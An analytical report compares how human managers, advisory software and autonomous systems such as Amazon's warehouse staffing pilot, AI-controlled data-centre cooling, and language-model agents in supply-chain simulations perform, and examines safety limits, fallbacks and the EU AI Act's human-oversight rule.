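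Managers complained that the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. They said it moved people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning employees who had nothing to do. Some employees couldn't receive a new task while the systems synchronised. One manager blamed the automatic staffing changes for packages that kept circulating in the building when staff should have dealt with them the first time.

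Another complaint was that the software reacted too strongly to short drops in package volume. According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the dispute, the workload could recover within minutes. Suppose a late truck leaves six people with nothing to do, and the other work area is five minutes' walk away, so going there and back takes each person ten minutes. If the truck arrives after six minutes, leaving them where they are wastes 36 minutes of labour, while moving them wastes 60. The move is worthwhile only if the gap lasts more than ten minutes. Good software would allow for walking time, but it still couldn't account for a truck already at the gate if nobody had recorded its arrival.

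Some managers had a less persuasive reason, which was that they wanted to keep more employees in their own areas to protect productivity there. An extra person can improve one area's results even when another area needs that person more. Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing and inaccurate records of working hours at some sites, which would make both the software's recommendations and the managers' results harder to judge.

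### The planned enforcement and Amazon's reply

Amazon staff concluded in one document that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models. Researchers also blamed old habits at Zara, but they had data on the managers' prices to support that claim. The available evidence on Amazon is mainly internal documents and messages.

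The planning documents set enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Amazon would track managers' changes more closely and then limit how far they could depart from the recommendations. Managers would still have some choice within those limits, but larger disagreements would be settled automatically in the software's favor. In August 2026, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the stricter controls as a plan.

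Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology in a small number of American warehouses to help managers adjust staffing as package volumes changed. Amazon said the software gave managers better information to make staffing more consistent, and that managers remained responsible for the final decisions.

Amazon also said that some of the reported views came from an early planning document, which recorded isolated observations from the pilot and didn't reflect how the system now worked. It said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The messages came from a handful of managers in a channel meant for constructive feedback. Amazon said it would keep improving the software with test results and employees' comments before any wider rollout, and that it was too early to draw broad conclusions. Its plans for expansion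 could still change.

Amazon's statement and the documents don't necessarily conflict. Managers may have the final say in the current pilot even if Amazon plans to limit that later. Amazon also aims for more automation in at least one other staffing tool, the Automated Labor Assumptions Platform. AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* says that the platform supports labour planning at more than 100 North American sort centres and is moving them towards fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. But planning how much labour a building will need leaves more time to correct a mistake than moving people during a shift does.

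### Does Amazon need enforcement to measure accuracy?

According to one internal document, Amazon couldn't meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true, because if the software recommends 14 people for an area and the manager keeps 20, nobody sees how 14 would have coped. The car-parts chain and Zalando faced the same problem of missing outcomes.

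But Amazon can measure part of the software's accuracy without making managers follow its advice. The staffing recommendation depends on a forecast of package volume, which Amazon can compare with the volume that arrives. If the forecast is 700 packages for the next hour and 1,000 arrive, the recommendation was based on a bad forecast, whatever the manager did.

If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would also be missing an outcome, because it would see how 14 people coped but not how the manager's 20 would have done. It could compare the results with those from before enforcement, but package volumes change with the season and sales events, and the software keeps changing too.

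Random assignment would avoid both problems. Amazon could let the software decide a whole building's staffing on randomly chosen days and let the managers decide on the others. It should randomise whole buildings rather than separate areas, because moving someone into one area takes them out of another.

Such a trial needn't take long. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is

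days needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Suppose the cost per package varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, and Amazon wants to detect a difference of 2%. It would need 16 × 5² = 400 building-days in each group, or 800 in total. Twenty buildings could provide these in 40 days, although the trial would take longer if one day's unfinished work affected the next. Amazon would also have to count late packages and injuries, because an understaffed warehouse can look efficient if Amazon measures only labour hours.

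A gentler trial would follow Zalando's example and block only a random share of the managers' changes, with exceptions for safety.

In its documents, Amazon proposes measuring success by whether managers intervene less often, which is a much weaker test. Removing the managers' controls would reduce interventions even if staffing got worse. Target Canada's analysts similarly improved their in-stock figures by switching off replenishment for out-of-stock products.

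### What a company can learn from deviations

Enforcement also removes a useful source of information. At Alibaba, the researchers learned from the packers' switches which instructions caused trouble, and used this to write better ones. If Amazon's managers can't change a recommendation, Amazon can no longer learn from their overrides that the software overreacts when a truck is late. Amazon could still collect complaints, but busy managers may not bother to report a problem if doing so doesn't get them the people they need.

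But Alibaba's method wouldn't suit every override at Amazon. If a manager always keeps three more people than an area needs, software trained to expect this would recommend three too many and make the overstaffing permanent. Amazon could judge managers on the results of the whole building, which would give them less reason to keep spare staff. It could also ask for a short reason with each override and check it later, for example by seeing whether a truck the manager expected had arrived. This would help Amazon distinguish overrides based on private information from those meant to hoard staff, without forbidding both.

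Packing errors are also easier to tolerate than staffing errors. A packer who takes too large a box wastes some cardboard, while a manager who keeps too many people can hold up work elsewhere. So Amazon has a stronger case for limiting overrides than Alibaba had, but it needs evidence that its limits would block mostly bad overrides. Amazon says its projected savings come from hypothetical models, which can't show whether managers or the software allocate people better.

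### The people being allocated

At Alibaba, the packers who received the recommendations also did the work. They got easier instructions and could still choose another box. At Amazon, managers and the company are arguing over who should decide, and the employees being moved have to accept the result.

Idle time at a station may also give those employees a chance to rest, so software that removes it can make a shift more tiring even if nobody has to work faster at any task. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 workers from Amazon warehouses and observed workers' online communities. They found that algorithmic management tended to reduce people and their labour to numbers. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this experience is, and the researchers didn't test the tools in the 2026 dispute. But a system that counts only how many people an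 area needs could easily have the same effect.

Giving managers discretion also has risks. One Amazon manager asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy man would be far better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. This judgment may draw on useful information that the software lacks if the manager has watched both of them work, but it may be unfair to the woman if it is a guess based on age and size. Data on workers' strength and health could improve the software's recommendations, but Amazon would have to collect very personal information, and legal rules on allocating work might also apply.

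Workers may even prefer an algorithm if they suspect managers of favouritism. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse in which workers considered task assignments fairer, and worked more productively, when the assignments seemed to come from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers attribute this to workers' concern for equal treatment. But an impartial assignment can still be wrong for a particular person. If the software sends someone with a bad back to load containers, a manager must be able to reverse the decision immediately, and strict enforcement could prevent that.

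## Cooling systems and a chemical plant: from advising operators to taking control

Amazon's managers resisted software that enforced its own advice. At Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant, operators were tired of adjusting equipment by hand and wanted software to take over, which it did in both places. Most of the published results come from the companies that built or used the systems.

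### Google's recommendations in 2016

A data centre's computers produce a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Google built the system with its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Neural networks trained on past sensor data predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would not breach operating limits. Data centre managers then decided whether to follow the advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

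Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and PUE overhead by 15%. Suppose the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, including 4.5 for cooling. Cutting cooling by 40% saves 1.8 units, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the building's total. Evans and Gao published a graph of one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when Google turned the recommendations on and rose when it turned them off. They didn't report how many days the test lasted.

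### Direct control in 2018

The operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that applied its own settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set, the job would take 9.6 hours a day.

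Each cycle starts by sending readings from thousands of sensors to the AI in Google's cloud. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain and those that would break limits set by the operators, then chooses the one that should use the least energy. The data centre's control system checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them. This could stop a dangerous command even if the AI's software had a fault, but neither check can enforce a limit that nobody has specified.

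Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the system switches it off automatically if the AI violates a safety limit. Control then passes gradually to conventional rules to avoid sudden changes. The system is fully automated, although operators still supervise it.

Google reported that when the new version started, energy efficiency was 12% better than before AI control, and that nine months later it was about 30% better. It measured efficiency in kilowatts per ton, the power needed for a given amount of cooling.

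### Why the 40% and the 30% can't be compared

The system may have saved less once people stopped approving its settings, because Google gave the AI a narrower range of settings in 2018 for safety. But the two savings figures are hard to compare. The 2016 figure apparently compares periods with and without recommendations at one live data centre, while the 2018 figure compares several data centres with their own past.

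Gamble and Gao also don't say whether that past included the period when operators were following recommendations. Suppose cooling originally took 100 units of energy and the recommendations cut this to 60. If direct control used 30% less than the 60, it would take 42 units and be much better than advice. If it used 30% less than the original 100, it would take 70 units and be worse than advice.

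The measures differ too. If the computers do less work and give off a tenth less heat, cooling energy falls without any gain in equipment efficiency, while kilowatts per ton may hardly change. Gamble and Gao credit more training data for the rise from 12% to 30%, but the weather could also have contributed. One operator said the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% figure has been criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), which warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators would save.

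### A test on alternating days

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar system with Trane, which provides building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system controlled the chilled-water equipment at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

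Every five minutes, the AI considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each, and the AI used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It kept a combination only if

predicted temperature + uncertainty ≤ temperature limit,

with similar tests for other limits. It then usually chose the combination with the lowest score, where

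score = predicted power + uncertainty.

This invented example has a water temperature limit of 45°F:

| Settings | Predicted power | Highest predicted temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | Rejected (45.3°F) |
| B | 520 ± 40 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | Score 560 |
| C | 530 ± 10 kW | 44.3 ± 0.4°F | Score 540, chosen |
| D | 580 ± 10 kW | 43.5 ± 0.2°F | Score 590 |

The AI rejects A because A might make the water too warm, even though it should use the least power. It chooses C over B because its prediction of C's power use is more certain. About 5% of the time, the AI instead tried a promising combination with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result.

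It needed this variety because Trane's conventional rules had kept many settings constant. A network trained on those records learned to predict energy use from the conditions and ignored the settings. Zalando's software had a similar problem with discounts that were rare in its data. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the network's inputs more carefully and training it only on data from periods of AI control, although they had about ten times as much data from periods when the rules were in control.

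For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rules controlled the equipment on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it kept within the comfort limits about as well.

This is much better evidence than a comparison with past years. The researchers had also made the rules harder to beat by improving them before the test. But they fixed software problems during the test, and the AI saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, so savings over a whole year could differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

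The test also can't show whether removing human approval helped, because it compared the AI only with fixed rules. Finding out would require a third group of days, on which operators approved the AI's settings.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The Japanese chemical plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which used to belong to JSR. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and steam for the remaining heat it needs. A sudden change in the weather can make the liquid level in the column fluctuate, which can reduce product quality.

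Operators controlled two waste-heat valves by hand. The plant had tried to automate them with conventional software, including a method that uses a mathematical model to predict how a process will respond. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports that these attempts failed. Chai works for Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI.

Yokogawa (2022) describes how it prepared the AI to control the valves. It built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the AI learned there by trial and error, so its mistakes couldn't damage anything. Engineers then tested the AI on past and live operating data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, adds that operators entered the AI's valve settings themselves before it took direct control. The AI was therefore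 a decision support system at that stage.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set the valves itself, working through the plant's existing control system. The interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions are met) and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and staff had a plan in case the AI failed. Yokogawa reported that people basically only had to monitor it and that the products met the required standards.

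The operators were nervous at first. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. It is hard to tell from the valves alone whether an unfamiliar move is clever or a mistake. The liquid level is a better guide, and the plant later used a version of the AI designed to keep the level within 5% of the target.

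After almost a year of further testing, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control. According to a footnote, this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa didn't say how it had allowed for differences in weather or production. The figure isn't comparable to Google's 40%, which measured a different kind of energy in a different process.

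Yokogawa also said that the same AI model remained in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, however, a new and more stable version was put into use after a shutdown in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but they leave some doubt about how well the model works after the plant changes.

### The systems today and newer deployments

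The Yokkaichi system was still described as a success in July 2026, when Chai reported three years of full operation. In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its plant control system with AI functions as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

It is less clear whether Google's system is still in use. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that the algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres that July. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but doesn't say whether AI still controls the cooling. At that PUE, even a 40% cut in cooling energy would save at most about 3% of total energy use (0.4 × 0.09 / 1.09). The average PUE in an industry survey was 1.54, so many other operators have more to gain.

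In a newer industrial case, several of Yokogawa's AI agents control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) says it trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, using the plant's existing safety functions. It reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity use. It didn't give the baseline, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

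In some newer data centres, a person couldn't approve each setting in time. When thousands of AI chips start working at once, their power use can jump within seconds, but conventional controllers take three to five minutes to react because they wait for the coolant to warm up. Phaidra (2026), a company started by former Google engineers, reported that its AI responds to these jumps in under 10 seconds. In tests that included systems at the cloud company CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers.

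### What made the handover possible

In cooling, the results of a decision appear quickly and are easy to measure. A bad setting that uses an extra 60 kilowatts for five minutes wastes 5 kilowatt-hours, and the next cycle can correct it. A company that orders too much stock may not find out for months, and by then it has paid for the goods.

Most of the settings were also easy to reverse, but the number of chillers running and the order in which they started were not. To avoid wear, a chiller couldn't turn on and off more than once every two hours, so Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to decide how many to run. The starting order could change only every few weeks, and they left it entirely out of the AI's control.

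The AI also needed explicit limits, which were difficult to write. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on their results. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted settings, while others blocked actions that were safe under the conventional rules. The researchers and Trane had to correct these combinations while the system was running.

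Even a correct limit works only if the sensor enforcing it is accurate. One chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. An operator approving each setting might have rejected this as a mistake. But if the sensor used to enforce the limit had been wrong instead, the water could have become too warm without triggering the safety check.

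Finally, the operators had a fallback. In the two buildings, the conventional rules were the default, and the AI could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. If it broke a limit by too much or found no permitted settings, control returned to the rules. At Yokkaichi, staff can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these two valves means manual control. ENEOS Materials said it welcomed automation partly because experienced staff were retiring, but the plant will need people with their skills if the AI fails. Operators could keep in practice by occasionally running the column by hand, though this would use some extra steam.

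## Simulated supply chains: people with advice compared with software alone

Stock decisions take much longer than cooling settings to show results, but a game can simulate weeks of these decisions in about an hour. Games also let researchers give the same problem to people without advice, people with advice and software alone, which companies hardly ever do.

### How a small change grows in the beer game

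For decades, business schools have used the beer game to teach students about supply chains. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each hold a stock of beer. Every week, each firm receives an order from the next firm down the chain, ships what it can, and orders more from the next firm up. The factory instead decides how much beer to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy.

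In a standard setup described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), each firm starts with 12 kegs of beer and has 4 more arriving every week. It pays $0.50 a week for each keg in stock and $1 for each keg it owes. In the classic version, customers want 4 kegs a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive.

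Now suppose every firm orders as much as its customer just ordered, plus enough to bring its stock back to 12 kegs, and doesn't count beer already on the way. In week 5, the retailer receives 4 kegs, sells 8 and has 8 left. It orders 12 kegs, 8 to match demand and 4 to refill its stock. A week later it is down to 4 kegs and orders 16. The wholesaler has meanwhile received 4 kegs and shipped 12, so it also has 4 left. It orders 20, 12 to match the retailer's order and 8 to refill its stock.

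| Week | Customers want | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 56 | 84 | 68 |

Customer demand doubled once, and by week 8 the distributor was ordering 21 times as much as before. Orders swing more widely at each firm further from the customer, which is called the bullwhip effect. The retailer ordered 64 kegs in four weeks although its customers wanted 32, because it kept reordering the same undelivered beer. When the beer arrives, the firms will stop ordering and pay to store the surplus.

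If each firm had passed on the order it received, every firm's stock would have fallen to zero without any shortages, and the whole chain would have paid only $156 over the game. That rule does so well because demand never changes again, which the players can't know.

### Students with an algorithm's advice

Van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan (2024), in *Report on ‘Bringing Algorithms to Practice’*, used a different game, with one planner instead of four firms. Each round, before knowing that round's demand, the planner ordered parts or finished products, assembled smartphones and gaming computers, and shipped phones from the Netherlands to Germany. The planner had six tokens per round to spend on orders and earned points instead of being charged costs.

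The advice came from a neural network trained by trial and error. It proposed a complete plan each round, which the planner could either change or apply with one click. In a less strictly controlled trial, the algorithm alone had beaten about 50 people who faced the same demand.

The experiment took place at Tilburg University in spring 2023, with 150 students who each played three games of ten rounds. Their pay depended on their scores and averaged about €21.

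| Group | Students | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | No advice | No advice | No advice |
| Learning | 39 | No advice | Advice | No advice |
| Experienced | 38 | No advice | No advice | Advice |
| AI-able | 39 | No advice | Advice | Advice |

*Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, a set of slides on the experiment by Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan, reports that students applied the plan unchanged in 49.7% of rounds. Only 13 of the 116 students who got advice always followed it. Adherence was higher when measured by individual decision, because each plan contained seven decisions and students changed only 14.3% of them. Adherence also rose with experience.

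In game 2, the AI-able group averaged 26.2 points and the baseline group 24.8, a statistically significant difference. By game 3, the two groups were level, at 25.6 and 25.5. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that the advice helped only less experienced planners. Even that is uncertain, because the learning group didn't do significantly better than the baseline in game 2, although it had received the same treatment as the AI-able group up to then.

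The students didn't detectably learn to plan better from the advice either. Between games 1 and 3, the learning group improved by 2.5 points and the baseline group, which never saw any advice, improved by 2.9.

Students who changed the plan more tended to score lower. This suggests that following the advice would have been better, but the researchers had not yet calculated what each student would have scored by doing so, which they listed as a next step. Without those scores, the experiment can't show whether people with advice did better than the algorithm alone.

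### People who improved on the software

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received advice with software working alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 people ordered stock of up to three products. A standard formula calculated an order quantity from past demand, and in some versions a language model reviewed it. The score was profit as a share of what a perfect planner would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

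| Who chose the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person advised by both | 0.534 |

People with both kinds of advice beat the software alone by about 11%. They reacted to jumps in demand and seasonal changes, and they noticed missing orders. Some orders for one product never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on the way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes detected this, and people stepped in when it didn't.

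This is a rare case of human–AI synergy, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to be missing on average. It mattered that people made each decision, because occasional guidance didn't help. Baek and colleagues also applied a stricter test, comparing each person's score with either what that person would have scored without the language model or what the software scored alone, whichever was higher. Nobody played the same product both ways, so they estimated the gains using data from the whole group. The average gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products, although at least 30% of people gained on each. The size of the benefit could easily differ elsewhere, because the study covered so few products and one had a fault that the formula couldn't detect.

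### Language models in charge of all four firms

In December 2025, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, reported that agents using models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 could run the beer game without people and had overcome the bullwhip effect. The longer paper that followed, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), is less cheerful. It gives these average costs for a 20-week game:

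| Player | No help | Customer demand shared and spending limited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 11,743 | – |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 7,093 | – |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 652 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | – |

The small model is identified as Qwen-3 4B, from 2025, in the paper's text, but as the older Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed table. The headline claim that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with people is based on this model.

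The human players were students at Georgia Tech, not professional planners, and a few very costly games raised their average. The median team's cost was 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams did better than GPT-5 mini's unaided average. The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. Including it would raise the human average to about 20,350 but barely change the median. A typical student team therefore did about as well as unaided GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, though only one team beat the small Qwen model.

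Telling all four agents what customers were buying that week cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of how it varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Information about stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse.

An earlier test suggests the opposite of that last result. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B play the beer game, and all five produced a bullwhip effect. Giving agents information about their partners reduced it significantly. In one comparison using Qwen, one firm's orders swung 13.8 times as much as its customer's without this information and 4.5 times as much with it. The value of shared information seems to depend on the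 model and on exactly what it receives, so a company would have to test its own combination.

The spending limit capped agents' spending at twice total customer demand. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 and 3% for Qwen. The researchers could set a sensible limit because they knew future demand. A company has to estimate it, and a limit based on last year's sales could cause shortages if demand rose sharply.

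### Thirty runs of the same game

The researchers also ran a 25-week version 30 times with each model, keeping the instructions and customer demand the same:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

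Language models generate text partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different orders. The differences then grow along the chain, because the retailer's unusual order becomes the wholesaler's demand. The paper calls this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 kegs every week.

A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows how fast the differences can grow. Suppose each firm aims for a certain stock level, and random variation with standard deviation σ disturbs that target each week. The variance of the orders placed by firm k, counting up from the retailer, is then at least

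2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

Here θ is how many weeks of demand the firm wants to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.97. If σ is one keg, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 kegs for the retailer and at least 5.4 kegs for the factory.

Asking a model the same question 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't make the results steadier. The models made systematic mistakes, such as neglecting beer already on order, which made many of the answers wrong in the same way. Extra training by trial and error on simulated games worked much better, and so did the spending limit, which cut Qwen's highest cost by 45%.

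People aren't consistent at this game either. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of DeepSeek agents produced a bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those of human players. Among the Georgia Tech teams, costs ranged from 696 to 8,785 even without the excluded team. But that range is across different people, and a company can keep the planners who do well, while it can't keep only the good runs of an agent.

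An average can hide the risk of a rare, very bad run. Suppose an agent costs 1,000 in 29 runs out of 30 and 31,000 in the other, while a simple rule costs 2,200 every time. The agent's average is 2,000, so it looks 9% cheaper, but a small firm might not survive the bad run. Testing may also miss the risk, since ten test runs of this agent would all go well 71% of the time. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test in which models ran a simulated vending machine, used five runs per model, which would miss such a failure 84% of the time. The models' failures were common enough to show up anyway, and even the best models of early 2025 sometimes sold nothing.

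### Newer models against simple rules

Students are a fairly low standard in a game where passing each order along would work so well. In two tests from 2026, most of the newer models did worse than simple stock rules.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 in charge of ordering for a simulated electronics importer. Over 26 simulated weeks, hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier came and went, and the agent had to infer them from noisy reports. It also had to record its diagnosis each week, so that they could distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a bad response to a correct one.

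All four models identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The scale runs from 0, for a rule that refills stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning, to 1, for a statistical program that receives the same reports as the models. The program had an advantage because it was given the exact probability of each problem. The two models that did worse than the rule recognised the problems slightly faster than the other two.

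The two worst models also ran out of stock least often in weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem, which suggests that they paid too much for protection. In this game, shipping a unit by sea costs $4, flying it in costs $15, and failing to meet demand for it costs $20. Ignoring storage costs, the extra $11 for air freight is worth paying only if the chance of needing the unit is above 55% (11 / 20). An agent that flies in stock at every sign of congestion will have plenty of stock but spend far too much on freight.

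*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation based on the sales records of real vending machines. One agent ran 20 machines for 180 days, choosing products and prices, ordering stock and sending staff to refill the machines. Four of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, earned less than a rule-based system. Some improved one part of the business but lost the gain to stock and labour costs. For example, each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, so a visit that led to ten extra sales at a profit of 3 yuan each would lose money.

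### Checking an agent's orders

These results support giving the arithmetic to conventional software. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs more explicit constraints as it gets more freedom to act. A separate program that rejects any order larger than the free space will keep a warehouse within its capacity, provided the figure for free space is right, but an instruction in the agent's prompt may not. Dai and colleagues also want companies to test agents under the worst plausible conditions instead of average ones, and to decide in advance what will trigger a return to a safer method and who will handle it. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it as a whole.

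Baek and colleagues provide some evidence for combining a language model with an ordering formula. On 1,320 simulated ordering problems, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494 and the formula alone scored 0.445. When the model could adjust the formula's order, the score rose to 0.538. The model alone also responded surprisingly little to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost as much as storing a leftover unit, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. The formula's figure rose from 47% to 60%.

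But letting the formula set the final order doesn't always work best. When delivery times were fixed, the best arrangement was for the language model to estimate demand and the formula to calculate the order. When deliveries were unpredictable and some orders never arrived, that arrangement scored only 0.218, compared with 0.385 when the model made the final choice, because the formula assumed that every order would arrive.

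Hard limits have a similar weakness. In the beer game example, a limit of 16 kegs per order would have stopped the distributor from ordering 84, but it would also have blocked a correct order for 20 if customers had wanted that many. A company therefore needs a way for someone to approve exceptions. A limit on order size also won't catch a reasonably sized order for the wrong product.

### What the games leave out

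In the beer game, every stock record is correct. The vanished orders in Baek and colleagues' experiment are a minor example of dirty data, but nobody there had to cope with thousands of wrong entries, as Target Canada's staff did. An agent that manages stock well in the game may do badly when the stock records contain typing errors.

The four firms also can't negotiate. A real wholesaler who suddenly received an order for 20 kegs could phone the retailer and learn that most of it was to refill the shelves. Real suppliers may also agree to deliver early for a higher price or in return for an old favour. The beer game also has no new products, only one product with a steady history. At the car-parts chain, the buyers' knowledge was most valuable for new products, so the game may make people look less useful than they are.

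The successful extra training for Qwen used the costs of all four firms in the game, but separate companies may be unwilling to share theirs. When the researchers trained a separate agent for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no extra training. The researchers add up the costs for the whole chain and hold no firm responsible for them. Real companies would have to agree on who pays if a retailer's agent orders too much and a brewery makes beer that nobody wants.

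## The person who approves: what the law requires and whether checking works

In Baek and colleagues' ordering experiment, people improved on the software when they made each decision themselves. At work, an approver may have far less time. Suppose a warehouse manager has to approve 300 staffing recommendations an hour, each moving a named employee from one task to another. Even with no other work, the manager would have only 12 seconds for each.

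Suppose also that a glance at the screen takes 3 seconds, while a proper check takes 90, because the manager has to find out what the employee is doing and whether the other area really needs help. If the manager checks n recommendations properly and glances at the rest, the hour is full when

90 × n + 3 × (300 − n) = 3,600,

which gives an n of about 31. If 15 of the 300 recommendations are wrong and only a proper check reveals the mistake, the manager will catch one or two of them on average (15 × 31 / 300 = 1.55). Checking all 300 properly would take 7.5 hours of work, so the company would need eight managers instead of one.

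Whether the law accepts this arrangement depends on where the warehouse is and what the software knows about the employees.

### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about design. The maker must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names as a particular concern when a system gives people recommendations.

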